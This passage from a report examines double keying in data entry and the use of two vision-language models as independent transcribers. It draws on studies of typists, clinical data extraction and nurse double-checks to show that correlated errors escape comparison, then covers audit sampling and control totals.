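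The program that compares the two typists' records must first pair their entries, as a benchmark's scoring program does. Double keying can then find wrong values, and also omissions if only one typist skipped the entry.

Some organisations change the fourth step to save time. The Missouri State Archives described its rule for indexing old records in a talk published by the transcription platform FromThePage. If the first two transcripts of an entry agree, the entry goes into the final database. If they differ, the archive gets a third transcript and accepts whichever version it matches. Staff step in only when all three differ. This saves staff a lot of looking up, but two matching transcripts can still both be wrong.

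In a clinical trial described in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical trial data integrity*, the second clerk resolved each mismatch without a third person. The software stopped the clerk when the two values differed, and the clerk checked the paper form and chose between them. The clerks made 950 errors in 229,152 values (0.41%), mostly in text fields such as medications and medical history. Staff then compared 23,628 of the values with the paper forms and found 13 more errors. At that rate, about 126 errors would have remained in the whole database, but this estimate is rough because the staff selected which values to check.

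The list of differences also shows where the typists had trouble. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* describes a tobacco survey in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in which double entry found errors in an average of 0.7% of the fields about individuals. But the share of individuals' records with at least one error ranged from 0% to 64% across districts, so the average would have been a poor guide to any single district.

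Errors can remain even after every difference between the two typists' entries is corrected. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports error rates of up to 2.12% of values at four study sites before correction, and 0% at all four afterwards. The 0% means that no known differences remained, but any errors that both typists made would still be in the database.

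### The independence assumption

Double keying relies on the assumption that two people rarely make the same mistake in the same place. If each typist gets 1% of the fields wrong, and the errors are scattered at random, both will be wrong in only one field in 10,000.

Errors are rarely scattered at random, because some fields are harder to read than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 10,000 fields are badly printed, and that each typist gets 40% of those wrong but only 0.2% of the rest.

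| | Fields | Errors by each typist | Fields that both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors scattered at random | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Errors concentrated: hard fields | 200 | 80 | 32 |
| Errors concentrated: easy fields | 9,800 | 20 | 0.04 |

Each typist makes about 100 errors in both cases, but when the errors are concentrated, both typists are wrong in 32 fields instead of one. The comparison will still catch the fields where they typed different wrong values. But if a smudged 3 looks like an 8 to everyone, most of the 32 pairs of entries will match, and the comparison will miss those errors.

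The pooled error rates suggest that something like this happens in practice. Single typists got 0.29% of fields wrong. If two typists made independent errors at that rate, both would be wrong in fewer than one field in 100,000, but the pooled error rate for double entry was 0.14%, or about one field in 700. The two rates come from different studies, and the person who settles the differences can also choose the wrong value, so the gap doesn't measure shared errors. The gap is still a good reason not to estimate the final error rate by multiplying the typists' individual rates.

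### Ten million characters of German print

The largest test of double keying comes from the German Text Archive, a collection of historical books. Companies that offer double keying usually advertise 99.95% to 99.98% character accuracy. Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken, in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying* (2013), point out that these figures usually come from small samples, with little information about the texts or the proofreading.

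Their own test covered 7,208 pages from 170 books printed between 1780 and 1899, with 9.9 million characters in all. Over six months, 22 proofreaders compared the finished transcriptions with images of the pages. They found 830 transcription errors, or about one every nine pages. The accuracy was 99.9909%, or 91 wrong characters per million, while the advertised rates would allow 200 to 500 per million.

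The typists made more errors in older books, getting 281 characters per million wrong in books from 1780–1799 and 24 per million in books from 1840–1859. Haaf and colleagues suggest this was because the older prints were in worse condition and had more ornate type. Of the 24 groups of texts, only fiction from 1780–1799 missed the 99.95% mark, and only just. But overall accuracy fell short of the 99.997% (30 errors per million characters) that Germany's main research funder mentioned in its guidelines.

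Many of the errors involved pairs of letters that look alike in old type, such as f and the long s (ſ), an old form of s.

| Printed word | Transcription | Letters confused |
|---|---|---|
| Luft (air) | Luſt (pleasure) | f and long s |
| geben (to give) | gehen (to go) | b and h |
| Abſcheu (disgust) | Abſchen (not a word) | u and n |

The first two are silent errors, because each produces a real German word. A spelling check could catch the third. Haaf and colleagues compiled a list of impossible words and letter combinations to search for, but a person still has to look at each match, because the printed book itself may contain the mistake.

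Two typists are also most likely to make the same error in these places, since both are looking at the same worn letter. The study describes only the finished text, so it can't show how often this happened. Some of the 830 errors may instead have been differences between the typists that somebody settled wrongly.

Two typists can also make the same error because they both know what the text ought to say, and the program then finds no difference between their versions. One book has the misprint "drs Forſtes", and the transcription has the correct German, "des Forſtes" (of the forest). Haaf and colleagues counted this as an error because the archive wants to preserve what is on the page. VLMs make the same kind of correction.

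Shared instructions can have the same effect. In the German type of the period, one capital letter served for both I and J, and the archive told typists to write I before a consonant and J before a vowel. In one book, a misprint had turned the n after this letter into a u, so both typists followed the rule and wrote J where the word needed I. The archive later dropped the rule.

Any error the proofreaders overlooked counted as correct text, so the study's accuracy figure depends on how well they proofread. They were probably most likely to miss errors that make sense in context, such as "gehen" for "geben". Even if they found only half of the errors, the accuracy would still be 99.982%, slightly better than the companies advertise.

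The result applies mainly to running text. Haaf and colleagues mostly took consecutive pages from the body of each book and included only a few title pages, tables of contents and indexes. The archive also prepared the typists unusually well, with detailed guidelines and labelled examples for each book. A project that sends typists tables of names and figures with little guidance shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

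### Questionnaires

Double keying also works well on forms with little to interpret. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared three ways of entering questionnaires from 200 Danish patients with hip replacements: single entry, double entry, and a scanner with software that detected ticks in boxes and read handwritten numbers.

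| | Fields | Errors, single entry | Errors, double entry | Errors, scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick boxes | 21,608 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Handwritten numbers | 297 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For tick boxes, double entry and the scanner were both significantly better than single entry. They made only one error each, which is too few to show that they were equally good. There were also too few handwritten numbers to rank the methods. The scanner also had human help, because it stopped and waited for an operator when its software couldn't interpret an answer. This happened for 20% of the handwritten numbers and between 0.25% and 2.2% of the answers on the tick-box questionnaires.

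The error rates are very low partly because Paulsen and colleagues counted each box as a separate field, so a question with three possible answers counted as three fields. Single entry had an error rate of 0.04% per box but 0.17% per question.

Paulsen and colleagues checked the paper originals only when the three methods differed, so they would have missed any error that all three made in the same way. Such an error is less likely when one of the methods is a machine that detects ink in a box, but it is still possible.

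### When the source needs interpretation

Error rates are much higher when people have to work out what to enter. Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, used double entry to check several databases at one medical centre and found error rates between 2.3% and 26.9%. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misinterpreting the original documents.

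Double entry exposes a misinterpretation only if the second person interprets the document differently. A trial in China gives some idea of how often two people fail to correct each other. It concerned *evidence synthesis*, in which researchers combine the results of many published studies. They first extract the numbers from each paper, and guidelines usually recommend that two people do this independently. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results, and a preprint with the same title (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail.

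The participants were postgraduate students in medicine and health sciences. Each extracted data from ten studies of a drug and ten studies of treatments for broken wrists. They needed only four numbers from each study: how many patients were in each of the two groups, and how many in each group had a particular side effect or complication. The researchers had checked the correct answers four times.

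After working alone, 86 of the students formed 43 pairs. The partners compared their answers, marked the differences and discussed them until they agreed. They had no third person to settle disputes.

| | Working alone | After checking in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug studies with at least one error | 64.65% | 44.88% |
| Other studies with at least one error | 59.90% | 39.54% |
| Wrong numbers, drug studies | 36.31% | 24.07% |
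| Wrong numbers, other studies | 34.14% | 20.81% |

Over both kinds of study, students working alone got 35.2% of the numbers wrong. Checking in pairs reduced this to 22.4%, removing about a third of the errors. If the partners' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 12.4% of the time. Choosing the right answer whenever either partner had it would then have left an error rate of at most 12.4%. The actual rate was higher, so either the partners made the same errors more often than they would have by chance, or they often chose the wrong answer when they differed. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

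The pairs were better at correcting some kinds of error than others. The rate of wrong numbers in the studies fell from 52% to 30%. But the rate of *mismatching errors*, in which a student assigned data to the wrong group of patients, rose from 10% to 13%, which could be due to chance. Searching the paper for the number doesn't catch these errors, or other misfilings, because the number is there. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students paid more attention to whether the numbers were right than to which group they belonged to. Someone checking a table for misfiled values could easily do the same.

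The trial is weaker evidence about double extraction than the term "randomized controlled trial" suggests. The researchers randomized which ten studies each student read first, not who checked in pairs, so no group spent the extra time rechecking alone. The median pair spent 27 minutes on the discussion, and some of the improvement may have come just from looking again. The participants were students, and those with experience of this work made fewer errors, so the error rates may be too high for a professional team.

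The contrast with the German books makes sense because the tasks differ. Typing slips, such as a missed key, are mostly random, so a second typist seldom repeats them. When the two versions differ, a person can usually tell which is right by looking at the page. Someone who extracts data from a medical paper also has to interpret it, and a confusing table can mislead both people in the same way. If they disagree, the person with the better argument may still be wrong.

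Sometimes there is no single right answer. A paper might report complications both for everyone who entered a study and for the patients who completed the treatment. Zhu and colleagues didn't count the choice between these figures as an error. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* similarly separates errors from "differences of selection", where two researchers choose different but defensible numbers. A written rule about which number to use reduces these differences, but both people will be wrong wherever the rule is wrong, as with the capital J.

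### Checking work that somebody else has done

Having someone look over the first copy takes less work than making a second independent copy, but it works much less well for simple copying. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, single entry, or single entry followed by a visual check against the paper. Double entry was by far the most accurate. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of data from four drug trials, double entry remains superior even when one person types everything twice. That is plausible for typing slips, but a person who misunderstands a form will probably misunderstand it both times.

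A second independent reading has less of an advantage when the task is interpretation. Zhu and colleagues cite two earlier randomized trials that compared double extraction with extraction by one person and a check by another. In the first, by Buscemi and colleagues in 2006, the error rates were 14.5% for double extraction and 17.7% for extraction with a check. In the second, by Li and colleagues, they were 15% and 16%. *Data Abstraction Assistant*, which describes the second trial's design, explains that each pair of people used both methods, on different studies.

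These results have sometimes sounded more impressive than they are. A 2025 guide, *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews*, recommends double extraction on the grounds that a single extractor can make 21% more errors. In the Buscemi trial, a relative increase of about that size was only 3.2 percentage points, and the "single" extractor's work was also checked. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* reports that double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. One reviewer produced the trial's answer key and a statistician verified it, so it may have contained errors too.

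A check is also less independent if the second person already knows the first person's answer. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, describes an observational study in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second. Those checks didn't significantly reduce medication errors.

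A double check can miss an error even when it covers the incorrect step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made before the double check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step during the check without noticing that it was wrong.

The review of nurses' checks recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and finish checking before looking at the first nurse's verification. Someone checking a stock record can likewise count the boxes on the shelf before looking at the recorded quantity. Two VLMs used in place of two typists are easy to keep separate because neither has to see the other's output, but they can still misread the same page in the same way.

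## Experiments with two models in place of two typists

A second typist roughly doubles the cost of a transcription, but a second model adds only a few cents per page. If two models make different mistakes, a program can compare their records, accept the fields that match and send only the conflicts to a person. *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026) describes a similar filter for training data, which compares answers from several model families and discards the examples where they differ.

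The saving depends on the matching fields being right, because nobody checks them again. If both models write the same wrong value, it goes into the final record.

### Comparing whole pages

A page has one correct transcription and a great many wrong ones. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, reasoned that models that read a page correctly should produce nearly the same text, while models that fail should produce different texts. Their method needs no answer key:

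1. Several models transcribe the same image.
2. A program measures how similar each pair of outputs is, for example by counting the single-character edits between them.
3. It combines the similarities into one score, the consensus entropy, which should be low when the outputs are close together and high when they are scattered.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the program accepts a combined version. Otherwise a stronger model reads the page.

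The paper's worked example for the third step doesn't fit this description. It gives three nearly identical outputs an entropy of 1.09, and the same arithmetic would give three identical outputs 1.10, the highest possible value. The idea doesn't depend on that formula, since the average number of edits between outputs would work too.

To test the method, people scored transcriptions of 1,000 PDF pages for accuracy, from 0 (mostly incorrect) to 1 (perfect). Zhang and colleagues then compared two ways of using one extra model to predict the score. As a judge, the model was given the page and the transcription and rated how well they matched. For the consensus score, it made its own transcription, which a program compared with the first. The table gives the range of F1 scores across three extra models, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2-VL.

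| Human score | F1, model as judge | F1, consensus entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70.1 to 72.3 | 57.3 to 70.9 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 18.4 to 23.0 | 39.6 to 40.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 21.5 | 27.3 to 38.7 |
| 0.0 to 0.3 | 48.2 to 54.7 | 65.4 to 69.6 |
| Overall | 36.1 to 40.0 | 48.0 to 51.3 |

A second transcription was clearly better than a judge at picking out bad pages. It was no better at recognising nearly perfect pages, and was worse with two of the three models. This matters for silent errors, because a page with 57 in place of 75 is otherwise nearly perfect, and that error hardly changes a score for the whole page. The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

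### Comparing field by field

Comparing single fields keeps a one-digit difference from getting lost in a page. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, applied this to the 1887 to 1906 volumes of the Guides Rosenwald, annual directories of French physicians. Two models from different companies read each page. If their readings of a field match, the program accepts it. Otherwise, a person checks both versions against the page and decides. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the work, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

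The first pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, and the second was Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4. All four are 2025 models. For one page with about 380 fields, Yi had a reference that two people made without help from models. The error rates below are word error rates, which work like the CER but count words instead of characters.

| | Claude and Qwen | Llama and Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Words wrong, each model alone | 8.7% and 4.4% | 6.9% and 14.1% |
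| Fields in conflict | 18.4% | 26.3% |
| Words wrong after a person settled the conflicts | 3.0% | 0.8% |

The final reviewer corrected 16 fields, which left a word error rate of 0.3%. The person working with Claude and Qwen had accidentally left one whole entry blank, which explains part of the 3.0%. The final reviewer had also settled the conflicts between Llama and Grok, so the last check was less independent than intended.

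Yi then used the method to build a benchmark of 13,595 fields from 60 columns of print, selected from 210 partly because the models agreed on them. Claude and Qwen matched on 87.6% of the fields they could be compared on, and Llama and Grok on 85.6%, so people had to check only about one field in seven or eight for each pair. Across all 210 columns, the pairs matched on 79.7% and 75.1% of fields. An archive converting every page should expect rates closer to these.

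Yi also had a person check one randomly chosen accepted field from each of the 60 columns, and the person found no errors. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 4.9% of accepted fields were wrong, a random sample of 60 would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors.

### Multiplying the error rates

Yi gives a theoretical reason to expect a much lower rate than 4.9%:

rate of shared errors ≤ error rate of model 1 × error rate of model 2

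For Claude and Qwen, this gives 8.7% × 4.4%, or about 0.4%.

The calculation uses word error rates, although the program accepts or rejects whole fields. One wrong word in an address makes the whole field wrong, so the error rate for fields can be higher. On the test page, the two models' versions differed in 18.4% of fields. At least one version must be wrong wherever they differ, so the models' field error rates must add up to at least 18.4%, while their word error rates add up to only 13.1%. If each model got 9.2% of the fields wrong, multiplying their error rates would give 0.85%, more than twice Yi's figure.

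The larger problem is that the product is a limit only if the models' errors are independent, or at least don't tend to fall on the same fields. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

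A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors give no information about where the other's are. When the error rates are equal, a correlation of 1 means that both models are wrong on exactly the same fields. Suppose each model gets 5% of 10,000 fields wrong:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 73 |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 144 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 263 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

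With a correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong about ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the independent rate. Whatever the correlation, the two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. That limit is 5% in this example, and it is the only upper limit that follows from the error rates without a further assumption.

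Both models can get a field wrong without giving the same wrong value. If the page has 75 and the models write 57 and 76, the program reports a conflict, and a person can find the right number. The error stays hidden only if both models write the same wrong number, such as 57. If both are wrong in 2.6% of fields and give the same wrong value in 40% of those cases, about 1% of all fields contain a hidden error.

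That share depends on the type of field. Two models that both get a tick box wrong will always match, because there is only one wrong answer, and so will two models that both leave a filled-in field blank. Two wrong readings of a ten-digit serial number will rarely match unless the errors have a common cause. Agreement on a long number is therefore much stronger evidence that the reading is correct than agreement on a tick box or a blank.

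### The errors that survived

Two errors remained in the final version of Yi's test page, and both began with several models making the same mistake.

One was the surname Douvillé, whose accent is printed as a faint dot. Llama and Grok both wrote "Douville", so the program accepted it. Qwen also dropped the accent. Claude left out the entry, which created a conflict, but this was the entry the person accidentally left blank. The final reviewer then accepted "Douville" without noticing the missing accent.

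The other was the word "Taibout", which is hyphenated at a line break after "Tai". Claude and Qwen both wrote "Taitbout", and the program accepted it. Llama also wrote "Taitbout", but Grok wrote "Taihout". The person who settled that conflict chose "Taitbout". The two results matched, so the final reviewer had no reason to look at the field.

Yi blames the print in both cases, because the hyphen can look like a faded letter. The second error may have another cause. Yi calls the word a surname, but it appears in the address of a Dr Dubuc, just before the house number, and Paris has a Rue Taitbout. The models may have written a street name learned in training, much as the German typists turned the misprint "drs" into "des". A historian mapping the doctors' offices might prefer the models' version, but it doesn't match the printed text.

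Yi multiplies all four models' error rates to get a rate for the whole procedure of at most one wrong field in about 27,000. The test page had two wrong fields in 380. The formula leaves out human mistakes, which contributed to both errors. It also treats four readings of the same faint dot as independent, which they clearly weren't.

### How often models share errors on text questions

One page can't show how common shared errors are. The largest studies use text questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

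Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different developers. On the first leaderboard, a shared developer raised the rate of matching errors by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the second, having the same developer or design mattered more than accuracy.

As models improve, the share of errors they have in common rises, so multiplying their error rates gives an increasingly misleading estimate of how often both are wrong. Better models don't necessarily make double keying worse, because they make fewer errors overall and the total number of shared errors can still fall. Some of the matching "errors" may also be correct readings marked wrong because of faults in the answer key, and accurate models would be especially likely to share these.

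Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied a model's agreement with itself. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers were the same, but the most common answer was still wrong in 48% of those cases. Across all cases, the most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so strong agreement barely raised the chance that it was right.

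Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions and counted matching errors separately from questions that both models got wrong.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The samples are small, and the result for Opus could be due to chance. Ding also warns that some of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

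Newer models show a similar pattern on a task that takes more judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to classify pupils' mistakes in 100 extracts from maths tutoring. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the answers two people had settled on. A majority vote of the models scored 0.57 against those answers, no better than the best single model.

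The correct labels were uncertain, because agreement between the two people was only 0.59 (kappa) before they discussed their differences. The most relevant finding for records is how the models handled missing evidence. Each model chose "not applicable" for only 9% or 10% of the extracts, while people did so for 21%. In one extract, the recording was too unclear to show the pupil's final answer, yet all three models gave the same diagnosis. Two models that both fill in a blank field would make the same kind of error.

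### Choosing a different model family

An obvious remedy is to pair models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. Each model judged whether claims were true or false, and the researchers measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. For most of the study, they read each model's judgment with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

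With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share changed little because the product of the error rates in the formula accounts for about half of the shared errors, and the correlation does not affect that half. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a user would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

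Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. Of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted, 8% to 37% were false across three sets of questions, but only 2% to 11% could be proved false from contradictions alone. The test misses shared errors when both models consistently prefer the false claim, because they don't contradict themselves.

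A classifier trained to detect shared errors from the models' internal activity had an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Its AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar kinds of question. A probe trained to recognise true claims did better on familiar questions, reaching 0.90. Neither tool is available to someone who uses a commercial model over the internet and can't see its internal activity.

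### From text questions to page images

These percentages don't apply directly to records. A model can get a science question wrong because it has learned something false, but it doesn't need to know any facts to copy a date. Multiple-choice questions also have only a few wrong answers for two models to agree on, while a name or number can be wrong in many ways.

Images do have their own causes of shared error. One is bad print, as with the accent on Douvillé. Another is the language prior, since two models that replace an odd word with a familiar one may well choose the same replacement. Karamolegkou and colleagues altered characters on printed pages in Greek and Arabic, and all five VLMs strayed further from the printed text than either of the older recognisers. *VisualOverload* (2025) gives an English example in which "accidunt" becomes "accident". Lee and colleagues found that some models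 rarely make such substitutions, so the size of the effect must depend on which two models are paired.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), at the Singapore bank OCBC, provide more direct evidence in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*. They tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on invoices and advertising orders. Reading the same page five times and counting matching answers was a weak way to detect errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73. Many errors were systematic, so the model gave the same wrong value each time.

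A score that combined image quality, a comparison with OCR text, the value's position on the page and several validity checks did much better, at 0.91 to 0.996. Merging the two models' outputs hardly changed these figures, but it helped the bank approve more fields. On real invoices, with errors limited to 10% of approved fields, the system could approve 39% of fields with Qwen, 43% with Gemini and 49% with both. A 10% limit is very loose by the standards of double keying. With a 5% limit, the system could approve only 28% of fields.

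In the clicking test by Shi and colleagues, a second model also caught more misses than a repeated call (61% compared with 17%), though it raised more alarms. Using two different models is therefore better than running one model twice, but none of these studies shows how often two current VLMs write the same wrong value in a field.

A VLM and an older OCR program might share fewer errors, because they work differently. *FinCriticalED* (2025) found that specialised OCR systems tend to repeat fixed errors on financial documents, while general models' errors vary more. But Yi tried older OCR on the French directories and found the output too noisy to compare. The pairing is more promising for clean modern print, where older OCR makes fewer errors and the VLM's language prior is the greater concern.

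### When both models have the same input

Two models can also make the same errors because of their input. Developers often give a VLM both the page image and an OCR transcript of it. In *The Legal OCR Trust Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Mahfouz tested how two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, used such transcripts.

On 217 questions about commercial contracts, adding an accurate transcript raised the share of correct answers by 10.6 percentage points for Qwen and 30.4 for InternVL. Mahfouz then changed three characters in clauses containing numbers. The altered transcripts raised the scores by almost as much, 10.1 and 29.5 points, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The models evidently didn't use the image to decide how far to trust the transcript. (The equal gains don't show how often they copied an altered number.)

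If two models receive the same OCR transcript and it has 57 where the page has 75, both can write 57 even though they also have the image. Comparing their records would then miss the error, because both values came from the same transcript.

On scanned forms, an accurate transcript lowered the models' accuracy by 5.2 points, and they ignored a scrambled one. On the contracts, transcripts helped greatly with questions a model had got wrong from the image alone, but did some harm on those it had got right. One way to keep the benefit is to give the transcript to only one of the two models, so the other has to read the page.

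A workflow's description may not reveal that its parts share an input. People would naturally call Claude Sonnet 5 a VLM, but *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) explains that the model read OCR text for the paper's main results. A model used this way can repeat OCR errors. On some receipts in *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), models filled in the correct field with a date or an amount that the OCR had corrupted. Dahl and colleagues' combined workflow for the physicians' directory had this weakness too, because both of its parts used the same OCR text.

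Two fields that one model reads from the same image aren't independent readings either, so comparing them can miss errors. A cheque, for example, gives the amount in both figures and words. *CARLAR Influence* (2026) reports that models often returned matching amounts even when the two amounts on the cheque differed or one was blank. When the researchers covered the amount in figures, the two answers matched more often. The models may have been filling in one field from the other.

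### When both models follow the same rules

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of errors that go unnoticed because models agree on them. Gun had four open models search 15,600 annual company filings for numerical loan conditions, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. The models read text, not images, and a program selected the passages for all four.

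Gun then had two other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, read a random sample of the filings in full. The new models confirmed a condition in 138 of the 140 filings where all four original models had found one. They also found a condition in 16 of the 220 filings where all four had found none. After weighting the sample and adding some known cases, Gun estimated that 5.2% of the unanimous "none" answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.2%). About one in eight filings that contained a condition had been missed by all four original models.

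All 16 sampled misses came from rules that the models shared:

| Cause | Filings |
|---|---|
| The instructions didn't ask for that kind of condition | 8 |
| The program hadn't selected the passage | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the program accepted only numbers | 2 |
| All four models found the condition, but the program rejected their quotations because the sentence crossed a page break | 1 |

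Most of these misses would have occurred even with better models, and comparing more models wouldn't have revealed them. Gun also changed one rule to count attached loan documents as well as the main report. The share of filings in which each model found conditions then rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points. The disagreement rate alone would have given little sign of how many filings with conditions the models had missed under the earlier rule.

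Like any study that uses models to check models, this one could miss errors that the new readers share with the old ones. Gun reduced the risk by giving the readers the full filings and a direct question, and by labelling 40 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. Of the 30 clauses with a settled answer, Gun agreed with the answer on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four.

### Auditing the fields that match

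Since the outputs can't reveal how many matching values are wrong, somebody has to check a random sample of them against the source. Gun's audit and Yi's smaller one suggest a procedure:

1. **List the agreed fields**, including those that both models left blank.
2. **Divide them into groups**, such as blanks, tick boxes, names and numbers, and draw a random sample from each. In Gun's study, an audit of only the positive answers would have found an error rate of about 1% and missed the main problem.
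3. **Read the original source.** The checker should use the whole page, not the OCR text or a selected passage, and should write down the value before seeing the models' answer.
4. **Calculate the error rate** for each group, and weight the groups by size to get the overall rate.
5. **Look for the cause of each error.** A misread digit may be an isolated slip, but a faulty rule can affect thousands of fields.

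The sample has to be large enough for the accuracy the user needs. If a checker finds no errors in a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as the figure in the second column, at 95% confidence.

| Agreed fields checked, no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Yi would therefore have needed to check about 750 fields, and find no errors, to confirm the 0.4% predicted by multiplying the error rates.

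The error rate of the finished record also depends on how well people settle the conflicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models agree on 8,500 of 10,000 fields, and an audit finds that 1% of the agreed fields, or about 85, are wrong. If people choose the wrong value for 5% of the 1,500 conflicts, they add 75 errors, and the final error rate is 1.6%. Settling the conflicts more carefully would not remove any of the 85 errors in the agreed fields.

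The user has to repeat the audit after changing a model, the instructions or the kind of document, because any of these changes can affect which errors the models share. The audit misses entries that neither model recorded, because it samples only fields on which the models agree.

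## Checking a record by its own arithmetic

When two readers make the same error, another number on the page sometimes reveals it. In an election table from a Minnesota manual of 1889–90, a broken 42 looks like a 12. A typist and Textract, Amazon's commercial table reader, both read it as 12, so comparing their versions would not have revealed the error. But the table also gives the column's total, and the entries add up to it only if this one is 42.

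That total is a *control total*, a sum or count stated in the source that the entries must match. Invoices state an amount due, and delivery notes often give the number of packages. Clausner, Antonacopoulos and colleagues report in *Towards the Extraction of Statistical Information from Digitised Numerical Tables* that most tables in a collection of 70,000 British public-health reports have row totals, column totals or other sums. A count that a model writes beside its own list of objects isn't a control total, because it doesn't come from the source.

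### Right digits in the wrong cells

*Table Vision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026) describes TableVision, a system for converting old American election registers. Each row of a register is a town or ward, each column is a candidate, and each county's rows end with a total. TableVision has Claude models read every column twice, and it accepts a column only if the entries add up exactly to the printed total.

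Zhou and Snyder built the system around totals because many errors in such tables are correctly read numbers put in the wrong cell. On parts of clean pages containing 1,214 numbers, the best open-source reader, docTR, reproduced 99.0% of the digits but put only 83.7% of the numbers in the correct cell. It got 11 of the 30 columns completely right. The main problem was blank cells, which the registers print as a row of dots. docTR wrote nothing for the dots, so the numbers after them moved one column to the left. On a page where 144 of the 448 cells were blank, it read 98.6% of the digits correctly but put half the numbers in the wrong place. When a program used each number's position on the page to choose its column, the share in the correct cell rose from 83.7% to 97.9%.

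Some other readers don't have this weakness. Textract misread only one of 1,356 numbers on clean pages. But on three poor scans of the 1888 Iowa returns, it read the tables sideways and put only one of 1,494 numbers in the correct cell. In a June 2026 run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 99.2% of those numbers in the correct cell.

### The residual

The *residual* is the sum of the record's entries minus the printed total. Suppose the delivery note with gloves 40, masks 12 and syringes 75 also has a printed total of 127.

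| Quantities in the record | Error | Sum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 12, 75 | None | 127 | 0 |
| 40, 12, 75, 20 | Fabrication (gowns 20) | 147 | +20 |
| 40, 75 | Omission (no masks) | 115 | −12 |
| 40, 12, 57 | Substitution (57 for 75) | 109 | −18 |
| 12, 40, 75 | Misfiling (gloves and masks swapped) | 127 | 0 |

A residual can also come from the source, since clerks and printers make mistakes in addition. Zhou and Snyder therefore split it into three parts. Let

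- *S* be the sum of the entries in the record,
- *T′* be the total as the reader read it,
- *T* be the total printed on the page,
- *P* be the sum of all the entries printed on the page,
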